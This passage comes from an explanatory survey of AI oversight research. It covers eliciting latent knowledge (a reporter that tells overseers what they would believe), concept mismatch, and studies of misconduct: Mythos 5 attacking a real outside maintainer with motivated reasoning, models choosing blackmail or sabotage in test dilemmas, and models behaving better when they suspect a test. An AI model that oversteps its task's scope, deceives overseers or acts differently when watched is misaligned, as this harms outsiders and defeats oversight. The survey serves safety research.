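If the training data contains no mistakes, the outcome depends on which rule training finds more easily, and Christiano assumes this is usually the simpler one. IntendedAnswer needs c, which could be very complicated if the AI's states are unlike ours, whereas HumanAnswer needs a model of how people see the world. It is hard to compare their complexity because an AI that has its own world model and c can nearly reconstruct the human model from them. Christiano thought it plausible that HumanAnswer is simpler, but wasn't confident in the argument. If the natural abstraction hypothesis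 holds for the concepts that overseers use, c may be fairly simple.

Developers might also exploit an oddity in HumanAnswer, which in effect turns the AI's state into a video and then works out what a person would infer from it. It labels a perfect fake as a real cat, but labels an almost identical fake with a visible glitch as a fake. A correct translation would label both as fakes. Christiano considered penalising such jumps in the answer between similar states during training, but could not find a way to do it. A developer would need to know which of the AI's states are close to each other, and that already requires some understanding of S′.

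### What a correct translation leaves out

Even if training succeeds and the AI follows IntendedAnswer, its answers omit information, because the translation c maps many different AI states to the same human state. If the AI's model includes bacteria and the person's doesn't, c drops every fact about where the bacteria are. The person learns that Alice is sick, but sickness seems random to them.

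In Christiano's more worrying example, an AI's plan involves building tiny machines of a kind that people have no concept of. The machines could easily overpower people, and computers made out of the machines are steering the future. But when the AI translates its plan into human terms, people seem to be in control, so an overseer who asks "Are we in control?" may be told "yes".

The formal model doesn't settle whether a translation that produces this "yes" is correct. People have never had to decide whether "in control" applies when something they cannot conceive of could overrule them at any moment, so their past use of the words doesn't determine the right translation.

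Whether a truthful answer reveals a problem can depend on the question. Imagine that a robot surgeon turns a pet dog into its own mirror image, down to the molecules. The dog looks healthy and every organ works, but it can't digest any food on Earth because its body chemistry now has the opposite handedness. If the owner asks whether the dog will be healthy after the operation, the answer may be "yes". But if the owner asks whether it will be able to live on dog food, the answer will be "no", which the owner can understand without having heard of molecular handedness.

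An AI could also warn people when its answer leaves something out. Someone in 1763 who owned a lump of jade could not have known that "jade" covers two different minerals. If a plan would turn one mineral into the other, the answer to "Will I still have my jade?" is "yes", although the owner might care about the difference once they learned of it. The AI could check whether its answer would change if people later refined their concepts in various ways, and attach a warning if it would. But a very advanced AI might have to attach the warning to almost everything it says.

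### Whether every harm shows up in human terms

Christiano first thought that events people can't understand, such as the actions of tiny machines, were a severe problem. He later came to a more optimistic, though tentative, view that such events are harmful only if they have consequences people can understand, so overseers can ask about those consequences. This view assumes that people otherwise stay competitive with the AI, which in practice would require trustworthy AI help that can foresee events as well as the AI they are overseeing.

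The view is more plausible if overseers don't need to evaluate the whole future at once. For now, people mainly want to stay safe, keep their options open and think clearly about what to do next. They can describe these aims in human terms. If people achieve these aims, they will eventually learn about the tiny machines and can then decide what to do about them.

Delayed effects are one test of this view. Suppose the machines do nothing noticeable for thirty years and then shut down the world's power stations. An overseer who asks about the next month will get a truthful and reassuring answer. Christiano replies that if the AI is causing the shutdown, or could prevent it, it must be reasoning in some way about the long run, so people need trustworthy answers about that too. Even if the machines do the reasoning themselves, the AI either understands in general what they will do or simulates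 them in detail, and in both cases there is knowledge to translate.

This reply works for harm that an AI plans or foresees, but not for accidents. If nobody, including the AI, has worked out that the machines will fail in thirty years, no truthful answer will reveal it. People run the same risk with technologies they invent themselves, so this isn't really a problem of concepts. The condition about competitiveness matters more. If the AI helping the overseers can predict ten years ahead and the AI they oversee can predict thirty, they could miss a harm timed for the twentieth year.

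Changes to how people deliberate are a harder test, because they affect the people who judge the outcome. Christiano imagines that the tiny machines slightly alter events in people's brains that had seemed random, so that people eventually choose to make more paperclips. If an overseer asks whether people will be happy with their choices in thirty years, the truthful answer may be "yes".

Christiano responds that people can understand the bias even if they can't understand the machines. Anyone who learned that supposedly random events in their brain consistently favoured paperclips would stop trusting their own conclusions. The bias could be very small. Suppose each event would favour paperclips 50% of the time by chance, and the machines raise this to 50.1%. No single event would look suspicious, but over a million events the excess would be two standard errors, which is enough to raise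 suspicion. However, counting them requires knowing which brain events favour paperclips, and perhaps only the AI knows that. The overseer would then have to think of asking whether anything was pushing people towards a particular conclusion.

What counts as pushing is also unclear. Teachers and good arguments change people's minds in predictable directions too, and we don't usually call that manipulation. Whether an influence is manipulative depends on a standard of good thinking, and Yudkowsky expected AIs to differ from people most on reflective concepts like this one. Christiano's view is therefore convincing for harms such as injury or lost equipment, which people can recognise whatever caused them, but weaker for influences on human judgement. Truthful answers would protect people from those influences only if the AI had translated "manipulate" correctly for kinds of influence that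 nobody has met before.

### The diamond in the vault

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how to get truthful answers in the first place. Their example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Its predictor takes the video so far and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI searches for a series of actions whose predicted video looks good to people.

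Some plans might look good because a thief takes the diamond and leaves a screen showing a picture of it in front of the camera. To predict that the camera will keep showing a diamond, the predictor must somehow account for the screen. Its information about the screen is latent knowledge, which a model uses but does not reveal in its output.

To get at this knowledge, the developers add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They train it on simple burglaries that people can follow. Two kinds of reporter would do equally well in this training. One is a direct translator, which follows IntendedAnswer. For instance, the predictor might record what is at every point in space, while a person thinks only of places such as "in the vault" and "in the robber's bag". The direct translator looks up the diamond's coordinates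 and checks which of these places contains them. The other is a human simulator, which follows HumanAnswer and reports what a person who watched the predicted video would believe.

The human simulator would answer that the diamond is safe even when the camera is filming a screen. If the AI searches for plans that get this answer, it may well choose plans that fool people. Faked videos that are rare in ordinary footage could become common under the plans it selects.

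Christiano and colleagues only count clear failures, in which the model understands the question, its answer is plainly wrong, and it has the information to tell that the answer is wrong. A thief swapping the diamond for a fake is a clear case, but a thief replacing its carbon atoms one at a time over many years is not. So the vault problem can arise even when the person and the model agree on what a diamond is.

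### Attempts to rule out the human simulator

The report develops its ideas through a game in which a builder proposes a training method and a breaker describes a situation where that method would produce a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues want a method that works even in the worst case, so even one plausible counterexample is enough to reject a method.

The builder might have a person operate the vault and try to fool other people, then use what the operator knows as the correct answer. A reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer would now get some answers wrong, but one that simulates an extremely careful viewer, who checks for every trick a human could devise, would get them right. This second reporter would still miss a trick that relies on physics no human understands.

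AI assistants could teach people more of that physics. The breaker replies that a network can sometimes learn to predict something, such as how a protein folds, using far less computation than explaining it would take. Bringing people's understanding up to the predictor's level might then take too much computation to be practical. The builder's last idea about data is for people to adopt whatever model of the world predicts best. But the best model might contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond, so a person who used it wouldn't know how to answer the question either.

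Christiano and colleagues then consider penalties on how the reporter works, rather than on the answers it gives. The table lists four of these and a fifth from the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*.

| What training penalises | Why this might favour the direct translator | How a human simulator could still win |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | It needs a dictionary, not a whole model of a person | For a large predictor, the dictionary may be the more complex of the two |
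| Computing time | It can reuse what the predictor has already worked out | The training questions may be so easy that simulating a person is quicker |
| Reliance on the predictor's final steps | It can locate the diamond before the predictor has finished the video | The predictor may settle what people will believe before it settles what happens |
| Working with many different predictors | Its dictionary fits only one predictor | It can check for the right predictor and talk nonsense with any other |
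| Answers that vary too little | Its answers depend on details that people can't see | It can use those details to vary its answers at random |

In the cat example, a reporter that varied its answers at random would call about two of every 1,000 cat videos fake and the rest real. The videos it called fake would be no more likely than the others to be fake.

Christiano and colleagues were most hopeful about limiting computing time, especially if developers also compare answers across similar situations. If two burglaries are almost identical except that the screen tears in one, a reporter that mentions the screen only when it tears is probably simulating a person.

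A later proposal would make the AI do part of its predicting inside a simulated human mind, so that it has to translate its knowledge into human terms to predict well. But the AI could instead show the simulated person footage from imaginary extra cameras. This would help with prediction and give the right answers in training, but the AI would not report a theft that could also fool the extra cameras.

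These counterexamples are hypothetical and don't describe existing models. A method that fails in the worst case might still work on every model that developers build. Christiano and colleagues want methods that work even in the worst case because they fear that others may stop working without much warning once AI systems can outsmart people.

### Interpretations that make every answer true

A critic of the report used mathematical logic to argue that even a guaranteed translator might not help. The argument treats the teacher's answers as a list of sentences, and the predictor's internal activity as the things those sentences could be about. An interpretation links each word to something in the predictor. Training rewards any interpretation that makes the teacher's answers true, even if the teacher meant something else. For example, if "diamond" refers to a diamond-shaped image on the camera,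 then "the diamond is in the vault" is true when a screen shows one. A reporter that used this interpretation would, in a sense, translate honestly but still mislead the overseer.

Logic gives a general reason to expect such interpretations. Gödel's completeness theorem implies that any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic, a standard formal language, has some interpretation that makes all of them true. The critic worries that training could find a general procedure for building interpretations to suit whatever the teacher says. This resembles Quine's problem of translation, with the predictor in place of the speakers, except that the predictor can't reject a bad translation as the speakers could.

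More data helps rule out interpretations that fit by chance. Suppose a predictor has a billion internal switches, each on or off at random in every training case. Twenty yes-or-no answers can form about a million patterns, so roughly 950 switches would match the teacher's answers by chance. With forty answers, there would be less than one chance in a thousand that any switch did. But more data doesn't rule out a switch that tracks the image on the camera, because its match isn't a coincidence. It will keep matching as long as the teacher can see through every fake in the training cases, and if the teacher is ever fooled, it will match the teacher's answers better than a switch that tracks the diamond itself.

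The critic proposed training the reporter on the judgements of experts who study the predictor's internal workings. These experts could also trace each internal representation from its first appearance in training, as historians can trace the name "Neptune" back to the planet's discovery in 1846. This training would favour a reporter that uses the predictor's structure, but the reporter would also learn any mistakes the experts make consistently.

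### Where the research stands in 2026

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove that rewarding correct answers cannot guarantee honest ones. They define an honest answer as the one the AI considers most probable. In one of their examples, an AI learns from an engineer's labels to judge whether code is correct. If the engineer makes mistakes that the AI can learn to predict, such as always overlooking one kind of bug, every AI that performs as well as possible in all circumstances will give the engineer's judgements instead of its own.

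Their main theorem covers an engineer who makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. If the training method does not favour any AI over others that do equally well in training, it may still produce one that imitates the engineer. The theorem shows that this is possible, not that it is likely. Real training methods favour some solutions over others, and developers can examine a model's internals as well as its answers.

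The proof doesn't rely on any difference in concepts, because Friedl and colleagues assume that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables and that every question clearly refers to one of them. They point out that without this assumption, it is hard to say what would count as an honest answer to a question about something missing from the AI's world model. They suggest that future work could build on *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (2025), which formally describes agents with different models of the same reality.

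Some researchers are trying to train AI to distinguish facts from human beliefs. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes an AI that estimates the probability that statements are true. In training, it would treat most texts as records that someone made a claim, and the truth of the claim as a separate statement. An overseer could then ask whether there is a cat, rather than whether people would say there is one.

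This only works if the AI gives the factual statement its intended meaning. Bengio and colleagues expect that it will, because a single fact can explain what many different people say, but they say this premise needs testing. They also acknowledge that the AI might have beliefs that no sentence expresses. They argue that their safety case still holds, because a dangerous AI would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and their training would not directly encourage this.

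*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a model under evaluators of varying quality, then tries to draw on the model's knowledge of what an ideal evaluator would say. The danger, as with the careful viewer of the vault, is that the model learns to imitate better and better human judges but still leaves out what no human judge could discover.

Other researchers want to read a model's knowledge from its internal activity. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one AI module to describe this activity in words and another to reconstruct it from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so, and other methods supported these findings. The training scores descriptions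 by how well the activity can be reconstructed from them, not by a person's verdict, so it doesn't directly reward saying what people would believe. But it doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions either, so a description could use a word in a sense that helps the reconstruction and misleads the reader.

In *Foundation Models for Oversight*, Steinhardt (2026) plans an assistant that would learn from many experiments on another model and answer questions about it, such as whether it deliberately underperforms. The assistant would first turn each question into a criterion that people can test. This avoids part of the vault problem, because developers can run more experiments on a model but may have no independent way to check whether the diamond is still there. To test methods that extract hidden knowledge, researchers can also create ground truth by training models to keep known secrets,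 as Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) do in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*.

AI systems may not speed up work on latent knowledge as much as other safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Yueh-Han, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed training methods to reduce ten known failures, including deception and flattery of users, and their best methods outperformed those of 28 experienced human researchers. The agents could measure their progress because these failures have public benchmarks. Yueh-Han and colleagues name eliciting latent knowledge as a task that is hard to supervise, and on such tasks people can misjudge an automated researcher's work and miss its errors.

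The Alignment Research Center, which published the 2021 report, now has a plan that relies less on asking questions. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes the aim as estimating from a model's internal structure how often it would cause a catastrophe, then training it until the estimate is acceptably low. One of the centre's best results so far is a method that estimates the average output of a simple kind of neural network more efficiently than running it on random inputs. The plan now includes an optional check on whether a model's outputs look good "for the right reasons". But it still needs a precise mathematical function that scores a model's outputs, or perhaps states of the world. If the function has to score states of the world by whether people are still in control, the designers must decide which of the AI's states count as human control.

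## What happens when a model applies a human word in its own sense?

People use words to direct AI systems as well as to question them. A developer writes that a model must avoid "harmful" acts, a company lets its agent take only "authorised" actions, and trainers show a model examples of "safe" behaviour. If the model applies such a word to different cases than people intend, it can break a rule without detecting the violation, as the billing agent could with "tested".

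Suppose the same company also tells its agent to make only authorised changes. The engineers mean changes that someone responsible for the system has approved, but the agent counts any change as authorised if nobody has forbidden it. In almost all ordinary work, both senses allow the same changes. But if the agent finds a customer database that nobody mentioned and that it could edit to finish sooner, it would count the edit as authorised and the engineers would not.

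Something similar happened in simulated cybersecurity exercises run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) reports that models sometimes attacked parties outside the exercise. In their reasoning, some of these models treated a routine message to continue with the task as authorisation for the attack. They may have had a loose concept of authorisation or understood the word and wanted an excuse.

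### Whether concepts must come before values

Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argue in *Concept Alignment* that developers cannot give an AI human values until it shares the concepts people use to understand the world. They illustrate this with a young child and an adult who look at equal amounts of liquid in a short, wide glass and a tall, thin one. The child thinks the tall glass contains more, even after watching someone pour the same amount into each. The child and the adult might agree that everyone should get the same amount of juice and still disagree about whether a particular division is fair.

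Their examples from machines are more serious. A self-driving car killed a pedestrian because, they write, the system had no concept of someone crossing the road away from a crosswalk. An image classifier learned to label the snow in the background of wolf photographs "wolf". A rule such as "never hit a pedestrian" does little good if the car doesn't count the person in front of it as a pedestrian.

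Rane and colleagues also argue that fluent language doesn't prove shared meaning. They rely on Quine's argument that a speaker's behaviour fits many translations, and conclude that people should look for a shared conceptual structure behind the words. They want stronger proof of understanding from a machine than from a person, because people have similar bodies and experiences and so can assume more about each other.

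One reply is that language models have already learned human usage from text. The wolf classifier learned only from photographs and labels, whereas a language model was trained on text in which people call medicines, bridges and investments "safe" and argue about the difficult cases. Rane and colleagues accept part of this. They describe robots that start with a language model's representations of words and add sensory information, which they call a first step towards shared concepts. Later evidence strengthens the reply. When asked in AISI's experiments, most models consistently answered that attacking an outsider would harm a real person.

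But this reply has the same limit as Bushnaq's objection to Yudkowsky, because a model that can predict how people use a word may still apply a different standard when it chooses what to do. Rane and colleagues raise a related doubt about training on human ratings. The ratings change a model's behaviour, but nobody knows exactly how those changes affect its concepts or whether they make them more human.

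Concepts are also hard to settle before values when the word itself expresses a value. Two engineers can agree that a release has a one in 10,000 chance of failing and disagree about whether it is safe. To define "safe", they have to decide how much risk is acceptable. Rane and colleagues' order makes sense for words like "pedestrian", but developers who define "safe" or "harmful" are also choosing values.

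### Why a rare disagreement can matter

Suppose a person and a model agree on the safety of 99% of plans, and the model labels the other 1% safe when the person would not. An auditor who checks 100 plans at random has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of missing every disputed plan.

The model doesn't pick its plans at random, however. Say it draws up 1,000 plans that are all safe in its own sense, including ten that the person would call unsafe, and carries out the one with the highest score. The scores of the 990 undisputed plans follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The disputed plans have the same spread but a mean of 3. The chance that the model picks a disputed plan is then:

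P(disputed) = ∫ 10 φ(x − 3) Φ(x − 3)⁹ Φ(x)⁹⁹⁰ dx ≈ 0.97

Here φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal score falls below x. The formula adds up, over every score x, the chance that one disputed plan scores x and all the other plans score less. The best undisputed plan typically scores about 3.2, and the best of the ten disputed plans about 4.5.

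The result depends heavily on how much better the disputed plans score:

| Average advantage of disputed plans, in standard deviations | Chance that the model picks one |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 15% |
| 2 | 67% |
| 3 | 97% |

If disputed plans score only as well as the others, the model picks them only as often as they occur, so searching for the best plan adds no danger. If they score worse, the model picks them even less often.

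The calculation assumes that the scores are independent, that nobody checks the plan before the model acts, and that the model is always more permissive than the person. A stricter model would reject some useful plans but wouldn't carry out unsafe ones. The advantage of three standard deviations is illustrative rather than measured, but some advantage is plausible because making a plan safer often makes it worse in other ways. For example, a plan that skips the backup finishes sooner, so a model that doesn't count skipping the backup as unsafe will tend to choose it.

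The problem gets worse as the model compares more plans. If it compared only 100 plans, and the one disputed plan among them had the same advantage of three standard deviations, the model would pick that plan about 68% of the time.

Overseers are much more likely to come across a disputed plan if they check the plans that the model chooses instead of a random sample. If they checked the chosen plans from two separate tasks like the one with 1,000 plans, the chance that neither was disputed would be less than one in 1,000. They would still have to recognise that a plan was disputed.

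### Training on cases and training on reasons

Developers can't show a model every case that a rule covers, so it may draw the wrong lesson from the cases they do show. The AI company Anthropic worries that examples leave the intended lesson unclear, especially when that lesson is a complex principle. It has proposed training a model first on many documents that explain its rules and the reasons for them, and only then on examples of good behaviour.

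*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of training Claude, Anthropic's family of models. It tested models on fictional dilemmas in which an AI could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option 22% of the time on average.

The researchers generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained the model on about 10,000 responses in which the assistant behaved well. This reduced the rate only to 15%. They then generated new responses with instructions to consider matters such as honesty, established rules and human decision-making, and removed those instructions before training. The assistant still behaved well in every example but more often explained why. Training on these responses reduced the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of about 85 million tokens (short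 pieces of text) reduced it to about 1%.

A very different set of examples did equally well with only 3 million tokens. In these conversations, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice but never had to act itself. The situations were also unlike those in the test. The result depended heavily on the quality of the advice. The researchers had Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and without this step the rate was 19%.

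The model trained on advice also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on a broader automated assessment. Training on dilemmas close to the test improved the test score but didn't reduce misbehaviour on separate assessments like this one. Kutasov and colleagues regard such training as a risk in itself, because the developer loses a warning sign without fixing much else.

Training on cases may have taught the model a narrower concept, such as "sabotage in stories like these" instead of "sabotage". Or the model may have had the ordinary concept all along and learned to act on it only in familiar settings. Some of the evidence supports the second explanation. In one example, a model recognised blackmail as people would, writing that "using personal information as leverage could be considered blackmail", but it decided that its main goal mattered more and went ahead.

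Irrelevant details also changed how the models behaved. Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. The name doesn't affect whether an act is sabotage, but it could affect whether the model behaves as the character Anthropic trained. Safety training also carried over to the dilemmas somewhat better when the researchers added descriptions of software tools to ordinary conversations, though the model didn't need the tools. This is easier to explain as a change in where the model applies its training than in what it counts as blackmail.

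Another result suggests that the model's standards also differed from the developers'. The researchers tried selecting training examples with the preference model, which scores responses during training. This worked even worse than selecting examples in which the assistant merely avoided the unethical option. They think the preference model, like Claude at the time, was a poor judge of appropriate behaviour in these situations. If so, the model failed partly because it judged cases badly, as well as because it didn't act on good judgements.

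Narrow generalisation alone therefore doesn't show that a model has a narrow concept. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to put a model in a situation where it can act, ask it separately how it classifies the action, and compare its answer with what it does.

### Saying an act is harmful and doing it anyway

AISI ran a comparison of this kind after an incident in July 2026. AISI was testing Claude Mythos 5 on a cybersecurity exercise in a simulated network, with internet access on and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the most serious run, it tried to attack a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the exercise. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment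 failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that the incident caused no real-world harm.

During the attack, the model described the people it was targeting as simulated characters. Järviniemi and colleagues tested whether this belief explained what it did. They took the model's summary of its work from just before a key step in the attack and replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real outsider, and that attacking would have real consequences and wouldn't help complete the exercise.

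The researchers had the model start from each edited summary and either resume the task or answer direct questions about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise. A simulator without internet access produced the results of the model's actions, so the model could not harm anyone.

With about four clarifications on average, Mythos 5 began to say more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 clarifications. When the researchers added a section with an explicit instruction not to attack, it still continued in three of 25 runs.

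Other models showed a similar gap. Six of the seven in the main comparison often attacked in conditions where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The exception, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap: Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5. The other models that attacked may have done so mainly when they thought the maintainer was simulated.

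### A different concept or a concept that does not guide action

When asked, Mythos 5 classified the attack as harmful after learning the relevant facts. If it had a different concept of harm, we would expect it to still classify the attack as harmless. Its answers also changed in a sensible direction as it learned more about the maintainer, which suggests that it classified the case much as a person would.

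The model's excuses support the same conclusion. In some answers, it argued that a properly designed exercise would never depend on attacking an uninvolved person, so the maintainer must be part of the exercise. This argument is circular because it assumes that the exercise called for the attack. But the argument only makes sense if the model accepts that attacking a real outsider would be wrong.

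The model may have only been repeating what people would call harmful, while a different sense of the word guided its actions. A model may not sort cases the same way when it answers questions and when it acts. If it did have a second sense, we should be able to find a boundary that it respects when it acts. In a separate set of 100 simulated exercises, Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 60% of runs. When it stopped short, it mainly cited practical obstacles, whereas Claude Opus 5 and several other models mainly said that going further would be harmful or out of scope.

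Often the models didn't apply the word "harmful" at all, so their concept of harm couldn't guide what they did. In the replays of the incident, depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs in which a model attacked contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. This fits Kutasov and colleagues' finding that safety training based on conversations did not prepare Claude 4 models for tasks in which they acted. By May 2026, Anthropic had applied its improved methods to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, but Mythos 5 still behaved very differently when it worked on a task than when it answered questions.

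Another possible explanation is that the model has an ordinary concept of harm but attacks because it falsely believes that nobody real will suffer. This fits part of the evidence, since Mythos 5 often said that the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers about whether the maintainer was real, it cited a file showing that the project used an AI coding assistant. Many human programmers use such assistants, so the file did not help settle the question.

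Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers, and every one supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used such arguments more than any other model they tested, including less capable ones, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them well. The researchers call this motivated reasoning, meaning that a model reaches conclusions that would make it acceptable to continue the task. Anthropic found the same tendency in separate incidents where Claude models disregarded or misread evidence that they were on the real internet. It also found recklessness, a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a task.

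The best explanation for Mythos 5's behavior is probably that it shared the human concept of harm, but that the concept had little influence on its actions during the task, and that its beliefs about the target shifted to fit the plan. The explicit order not to attack supports this, since it stopped the attack in 22 of 25 runs, while information about the harm to a real person stopped it in none. The model evidently understood which action the order ruled out, but the harm alone didn't give it enough reason to stop.

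These findings remain uncertain because all of the evidence comes from cybersecurity exercises, and much of it consists of what the models wrote about themselves. The researchers suspect that training rewarded whatever reasoning helped a model finish its task, but they could not examine how Anthropic had trained the model, and their evidence is indirect.

### What an interview can tell an overseer

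An overseer might interview a model before giving it a job, or question a copy of it during the job. If the model's concept of "harmful" differs from the overseer's, it may sincerely answer "no" when asked whether its plan is harmful. The overseer should therefore ask about particular effects, such as whose files the plan will change and whether those people have agreed. They can also have the model classify borderline cases, see which ones it counts as harmful, and write a more precise rule.

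If the model shares the concept but doesn't act on it, a more precise definition won't help. The model already gives the right answer, and the overseer's mistake is to treat that answer as a prediction of what the model will do. An interview with Mythos 5 could have convinced an overseer that the model understood why attacking the maintainer was wrong, although it attacked every time it resumed the task. The overseer has to watch what the model does to find out whether it acts on the concept.

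The right answer could still serve as an alarm. An overseer could question a copy of the model before each risky step and stop the task whenever the copy labeled that step harmful. In the replays with many clarifications, this would probably have stopped most of the attacks at the start. It would have stopped fewer in the replays with few clarifications, where Mythos 5 usually failed to label the attack harmful and out of scope.

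An overseer who asks late in a task may also get a worse answer than one who asks at the start. Järviniemi and colleagues questioned Mythos 5 after every turn in 25 runs that began with all 16 clarifications. The longer it spent on the attack, the more often it said that the maintainer was simulated. But another model reviewed what Mythos 5 had observed, and judged that the observations counted against any link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of the runs and supported a link in only one.

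If the model has a false belief about the facts, the overseer needs to check those facts independently, because asking the model to investigate may not be enough. When the researchers told Mythos 5 to find out whether the maintainer was real, it concluded every time that the maintainer was simulated, while the other models often concluded the opposite. The investigation took place in a simulation, so it is unclear what a reasonable investigator should have concluded. Still, asking someone outside the task or contacting the maintainer is safer than relying on the model's account.

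Tests of conduct can also mislead, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the 100 simulated exercises, but they also suspected more often that their alignment was being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the improvement would carry over to real work, although Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a test in only 2% of runs.

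Limits on what an agent can reach don't depend on any of these explanations. If the exercise network has no connection to the internet, a model can't use it to attack an outsider's project, whatever the model means by "harmful" and whether or not it believes the outsider is real.

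## Do people draw wrong conclusions from a model's ordinary answers?

People often draw wrong conclusions from a model's answers, mostly about what the model can do or how likely it is to be right. Researchers have measured these errors much more often than misunderstandings of a word's meaning, but the same reading habits would make those misunderstandings harder to notice.

We usually draw conclusions about what a colleague knows and can do from their answers. If they define a technical term well, we expect them to apply it correctly. If they solve hard problems, we trust them with easier ones, and we take "I'm sure" as a sign that they know. These inferences work fairly well for people because these traits tend to occur together, but they don't necessarily occur together in a language model.

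A concept mismatch leads to an oversight failure in four steps: people and the model classify a case differently, a shared word hides the difference, someone draws a wrong conclusion, and no other check corrects the resulting decision. Drawing a wrong conclusion is only the third step. No single experiment covers all four.

### Defining a concept and then misapplying it

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as "slant rhyme" and "sunk cost fallacy". The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. They then had to decide whether something was an example of a concept, write an example that met certain conditions, and edit a text so that it became an example or stopped being one.

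After defining a concept correctly, the models failed 40% of the writing tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. They also misclassified a little over a quarter of the examples. The published figure for classification is 0.55 because it doubles the error rate, so that random guessing scores 1. On the writing tasks, failure rates ranged from 23% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 62% for Qwen2-VL.

Students can also recite definitions they don't understand, so a good examiner might ask for more. In a simulated stricter exam, a model had to define a concept and classify several examples correctly to get credit for understanding it. Models that passed were only modestly more likely to get ten further examples right.

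A bigger weakness is that the researchers didn't give the same tasks to people. Nobody who understood the concept would make some of the mistakes they report, but other cases are debatable. For the psychological concepts, experts labelled 40 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and ordinary readers might disagree with some of those labels.

A model that misapplies a word may have a stable concept that differs from ours, or it may use the word inconsistently. To distinguish these, the researchers asked each model to write an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate conversation which of the two it was. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, which suggests inconsistency. DeepSeek-R1 did so only about 2% of the time, yet it misclassified almost a quarter of the examples that people had written or collected. This is consistent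 with a stable but different concept, although R1 may also have written examples that were unusually easy to classify.

Other failures don't involve a different concept. GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, and then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it recognised that the word didn't rhyme, as a person would, but it hadn't applied the concept while writing.

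Where a model's concept is stable and different, these results support the first two links, that the model sorts some cases differently and that its correct definition doesn't reveal this. They don't test the other two, because no overseer took part. For the engineer in the billing example, asking an agent to define "tested" isn't enough. The agent may answer "the tests ran and passed" and still apply the word to a fix whose tests never ran. As with "harmful", the engineer would learn more by asking it to classify particular cases.

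The error rates come from models released in 2024 and early 2025, and today's models are far more capable. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, cautions that a result from an old model may still hold for new ones, and that only rerunning the test can settle whether it does. We therefore don't yet know whether a current model that can define a concept can also apply it, but we shouldn't assume that current models fail as often as the seven in this study.

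### From hard problems to easy ones

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people generalise from one answer to another. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question, and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements, using questions from 79 tasks ranging from law to arithmetic.

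For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one didn't change people's estimate of whether it would answer the other correctly. When people did change their estimate, they often had reasons that would make sense if they were judging a person. For example, participants became more confident that a model could do basic arithmetic after seeing it correctly answer a question about saving and spending. Llama-2 70B answered that question correctly but failed the arithmetic one. It also correctly tracked which positions three football players had swapped, then failed on an almost identical question.

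A more capable model can give its users more wrong answers if they generalise wrongly from its successes. Suppose model A can do only arithmetic, and its users realise this and give it nothing else. Model B can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but not basic calculus. Users who see it solve an advanced problem may give it all three kinds of work in equal amounts, and a third of its answers will be wrong.

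Vafa and colleagues tested whether this happens with real models. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one costs α. Someone who thinks the model has a probability b of being right should use it if b is greater than α(1 − b), that is, if b is greater than α/(1 + α). When a mistake costs as much as a correct answer gains, the threshold is 50%. When it costs 99 times as much, the threshold is 99%. For each question, the researchers scored people's beliefs with this formula, where y is 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong:

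score = y × b + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

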